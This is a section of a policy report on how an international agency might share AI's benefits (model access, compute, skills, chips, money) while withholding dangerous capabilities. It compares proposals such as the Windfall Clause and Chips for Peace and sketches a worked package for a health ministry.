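Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work among several bodies. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that states follow them, and help with skills, computing infrastructure and projects for the public good. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Such chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so most trade would continue. The restriction would matter to a state planning large data centres, but a poor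 state with no such plans would lose little by staying out and gain little by joining.

The models would come from a third body, a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies that would carry out the largest training runs. Belfield considers two ways for the partnership to share a finished model. It could give users in participating countries access through a central API, which keeps the weights in one secure place. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would fine-tune the model for local needs and run its own API. Belfield compares this second option to an enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. The international agency would oversee the transfer and the licensed operators, who might otherwise copy the model or fine-tune it into something dangerous.

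That comparison fits the central API better. Sending weights to a national operator is closer to shipping the enrichment plant, because the weights contain the whole capability. The partnership's members would also be rich allies that help pay for it, so its most valuable product would go to the countries that least need aid.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar coalition in "Chips for Peace" (2024), whose title recalls Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that have no AI industry of their own, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The shared benefits would partly compensate states for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe makes sharing one of the suppliers' duties, as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

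A duty to share AI's benefits achieves little without amounts and dates. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, leaves this duty vague. Its article on benefits only requires states to "collaborate in good-faith" towards effective measures, while the next article sets up a hotline, requires reports of dangerous development and protects whistleblowers.

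*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, which other plans often treat separately. It defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Dennis and colleagues' definition has no such condition, so it could include releasing a dangerous open model, which the framework's definition would rule out. Combining the three also gives a supplier more to bargain with, since it can offer money or training when a technology is too dangerous to transfer.

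| Proposal | What it would share | With whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access to advanced models, training, infrastructure | Underserved countries, or a broad coalition | Possibly, joining a governance regime |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Skills, infrastructure, permission to import advanced chips | For chips, states the agency finds compliant | Regulation that meets the agency's standards |
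| Allied partnership | Hosted access, or weights for a licensed operator | US allies and companies that take part | Strict security, with agency oversight |
| Chips for Peace | Benefits of safe frontier AI | Especially countries without an AI industry | Safety regulation and non-proliferation |
| Adan and colleagues' framework | Economic gains, technology, skills | Mainly developing countries | No spread of dangerous capabilities |

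Other proposals borrow from trade and health. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications across borders, modelled on the technology-transfer provisions in world trade law. It groups these together, though some are much harder to control than others. A supplier can switch off an online application but cannot take back an algorithm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggests patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together on easy terms. Pools helped spread cheap medicines because other manufacturers could already make the pills and mainly needed permission. But a country that wants to train its own model usually lacks chips and engineers, which a patent licence does not provide.

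### Sharing the money

A donor can share money without first deciding which models are safe. A recipient that wanted to buy chips with the money would still need a willing seller and often an export licence. Dennis and colleagues add that recipients may prefer cash to an AI service of equal value because they can spend cash on things unrelated to AI.

The best-known scheme is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. It would pay nothing until then, so it might agree while a windfall still seems unlikely.

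Suppose, for illustration, that a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on anything above that. World output is roughly $110 trillion, so the steps fall at $110 billion and $1.1 trillion. A company with a profit of $200 billion would pay

0.01 × ($200 billion − $110 billion) = $0.9 billion.

With a profit of $2 trillion, it would pay

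0.01 × ($1,100 billion − $110 billion) + 0.20 × ($2,000 billion − $1,100 billion) ≈ $190 billion.

This is close to the total official aid that rich countries gave in 2024. Under a schedule like this, the clause would matter only if AI made one company far richer than any company has ever been.

Such a company would also have the lawyers and political influence to escape its promise. It could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or keep reinvesting so it never reports a windfall. Dennis and colleagues expect resistance from companies and shareholders, and they note reports in early 2025 that some leading developers were still losing money. A clause based on profits would pay nothing in years without profits, even if AI were already putting people out of work. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a contract can be enforced in court and that American law gives directors wide discretion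 over charitable giving. That shows a company is allowed to sign, but doesn't give it much reason to.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that the clause acts too late. Predistribution means giving people the education and assets they need to take part in an economy from the start, instead of compensating them after others have grown rich. This would do more for independence than an annual cheque. Teaching skills is easy to reconcile with non-proliferation, but distributing models and chips could spread the capabilities that suppliers want to withhold.

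A public body could collect the money instead. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the gains must be visible, durable and publicly claimable to be broadly shareable. In the paper's model, raising the public share of AI's gains from a low level to about a third does as much for broad transfers as a large advance in AI capability. Going from there to full nationalisation adds less. Public claimability is the problem for an international scheme, because Niger has no power to tax a company in California.

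Ownership is one way around this. The same paper notes that Singapore and Abu Dhabi collect investment returns as well as taxes for the public. An international fund that bought shares in AI companies would have a legal right to any dividends they paid, which is more secure than a promise of charity. But it would need a lot of money at the start, and the shares could lose value.

Governments have discussed much smaller sums. Belfield reports that a French national commission called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. The Current AI foundation began work at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes running AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, which have experience lending to poor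 countries.

### The five tests, item by item

The table applies the five tests of separability from the start of this report to each thing an agency might share.

| Item | Is the dangerous part a distinct step? | Is the rest useful without it? | Does the dangerous part need a scarce input? | Can anyone detect diversion? | Does the separation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task applications | Yes, except for some biology tools | Yes | Usually, a capable general model | There is little to divert | Yes |
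| Hosted access | Partly, through filters and account checks | Yes, but less so for biologists and security staff | Yes, while the provider keeps the weights | Often, but copying through many accounts is hard to spot | For months, until open models catch up |
| Compute credits | Yes for frontier training, no for fine-tuning | Yes | Thousands of chips for frontier training, few for fine-tuning | The size of a job, but rarely its purpose | While the giver keeps the cap up to date |
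| Skills | Mostly, since frontier research differs from use and testing | Yes | Yes, chips | No | Fairly well, but nobody can take training back |
| Weights | Only if the developer removes it first | Yes, but removing hacking skill also harms coding | No | No | No, because retraining is cheap |
| Chips | No | There is no separate part to leave out | Yes, the chips themselves | Their location, partly; their use, rarely | Until delivery, unless the chips have built-in controls |
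| Money | Yes, the recipient must buy it elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if the dangerous goods are scarce | Partly, through audits | While sellers control those goods |

Applications and money are the safest things for an agency to share, while model weights and chips are the riskiest. A government that wants independence might rank them in nearly the opposite order, so an agency that offered only the safest items would disappoint some of its members. It could still share the weights of a model no more capable than those already online.

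*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that spreading computing power among many states could make it harder for them to agree on responsible use. Policymakers might therefore prefer to send chips to countries whose governments can prevent misuse. But a government's capacity to prevent misuse is closely linked to wealth, so this rule could exclude countries largely because they are poor. The paper suggests long-term technical and financial help to build that capacity. An international agency could offer this help before any chips arrive.

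### A package for a health ministry

Dennis and colleagues point out that a large amount of one resource may be worth little alone. Chips, for example, are of limited use without engineers. An agency would therefore do better to share several resources together. The following package is for an invented country with 400 public clinics and 2,000 clinicians.

**What the ministry gets.** The clinics receive a program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and works offline. Clinicians also get a tool that checks their notes for mistakes, using a hosted general model. If each clinician sees 25 patients a day for 250 days, the tool handles 12.5 million visits a year. Suppose each visit takes 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the release price of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the yearly bill is

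12.5 million × ($0.003 + $0.0025) ≈ $69,000,

or about $34 per clinician. Reliable electricity, internet connections and trained staff would probably cost far more, so most of the agency's money should go there.

The ministry also gets 5,000 accelerator-hours a year on a managed cloud platform. This is enough to fine-tune an open model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens about 17 times, but it is only 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold for systemic risk. The agency trains a team of ten to adapt models and to write medical test questions in the national languages. The ministry owns the questions and the other data it collects. A small open model on hospital servers takes over if the hosted service fails.

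**What the provider and the agency record.** The clinics' software removes patients' names before it sends a request. The provider records the account, the time, the amount of use and any warnings from its filters. It keeps the requests for 30 days in case it needs to investigate. The ministry can see the same records for its own accounts. The agency receives only monthly totals and incident reports. On the cloud platform, the operator records which model a user adapted, and the ministry's team tests whether the adapted model still refuses harmful requests.

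The provider could not detect misuse from the number of requests alone, because the clinics' 12.5 million requests a year are close to the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting to train its own models. The provider would have to learn what normal use looks like in each clinic and investigate an account that suddenly sends thousands of programming questions.

The suppliers do not give the ministry the hosted model's weights, advanced chips, or help with software exploits and dangerous virology. Some ministry staff may have good reasons to need such help. Researchers at the national laboratory could apply for individual accounts with fewer biology restrictions. An approved tester could use a restricted model to search the ministry's software for flaws and send back the repairs, so the ministry would benefit from the model's hacking skill without having access to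 it.

The agency and the suppliers review the list of withheld capabilities every six months, because open models have recently trailed closed ones by about that long. They review it sooner if an open model with one of those capabilities appears. The ministry tests the note-checking tool before launch and whenever the provider changes the model. The ministry first introduces the tool in 200 randomly chosen clinics and, after a year, compares their patients' recovery with that of patients in the other 200. If the tool has not helped, the ministry can spend the money on nurses instead.

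The provider may still block a newly discovered dangerous use at once, but it gives six months' notice before it ends the service.

### Objections to an agency

Private companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments controlled most nuclear technology when they founded the IAEA. An AI agency could promise access only if the companies agreed to sell it. This obstacle is manageable, because other international organizations also rely on companies for what they supply. The IAEA bought the uranium for its fuel reserve in Kazakhstan from a French and a Kazakh company, and Gavi pays for vaccines that manufacturers make. But an AI company or its government can cut off hosted access later, unlike vaccines that have already been delivered, so the agency would need both to promise to maintain it.

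An agency may not be needed if companies are willing to sell. Much of the health ministry's package is already on the market, and Ho and colleagues are unsure whether their Collaborative would do better than existing aid. One argument for an agency is that governments do little to help poor buyers. Dennis and colleagues report that the American export bank approved less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. But Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to arrange investment and partnerships with AI developers, which it could do without a new agency.

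An agency would be more useful for things that no company sells. It could test models in neglected languages and publish the results, or make a supplier keep its promise to give notice. It could also decide which foreign hospitals and utilities get early help from a restricted model, a choice that belonged to the US Commerce Secretary in June 2026. Gomes adds that subsidised access to a monitored cloud would keep more users where someone can audit them, though people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

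Conditions on access can also look like coercion. Belfield accepts that the Secure Chips Agreement could seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to its critics, and that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent new limits. He replies that American controls already block advanced chips, while his agreement would give excluded countries a way to regain access. This reply is weaker for China now than it was in 2024, because Washington now considers some chip sales there case by case, and it never applied well to countries that could already buy chips freely.

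An agency could reduce the resentment by basing the conditions for each item on how dangerous it is. A program that reads X-rays needs almost no conditions, access to a hosted model needs checks on accounts, and a large shipment of chips might justify inspections. None of these items gives a supplier a reason to demand a recipient's vote at the UN. Recipients would have more reason to trust the conditions if suppliers had to accept inspections too.

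The hardest objection to answer is that an agency that promotes AI may become reluctant to police it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it favoured the industry. The IAEA still does both jobs. In 2014 the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states that received its technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. But states that already wanted weapons may have been more likely to ask for such help, so the finding does not prove that the help was the cause.

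The IAEA can also withdraw help. In 2007 its Board cut or restricted 22 of 55 aid projects involving Iran, in line with Security Council sanctions. An agency that provided no aid could not have applied this pressure, although the pressure did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium.

Belfield would have one agency both spread AI and set and monitor its rules, whereas Ho and colleagues describe separate bodies for these jobs. Separate bodies seem safer, because AI changes so quickly that the monitors would often have to restrict something the promoters had just started to share. The monitoring body could still tell the Collaborative to suspend a delivery, and its own budget would not depend on the number of clinics connected.
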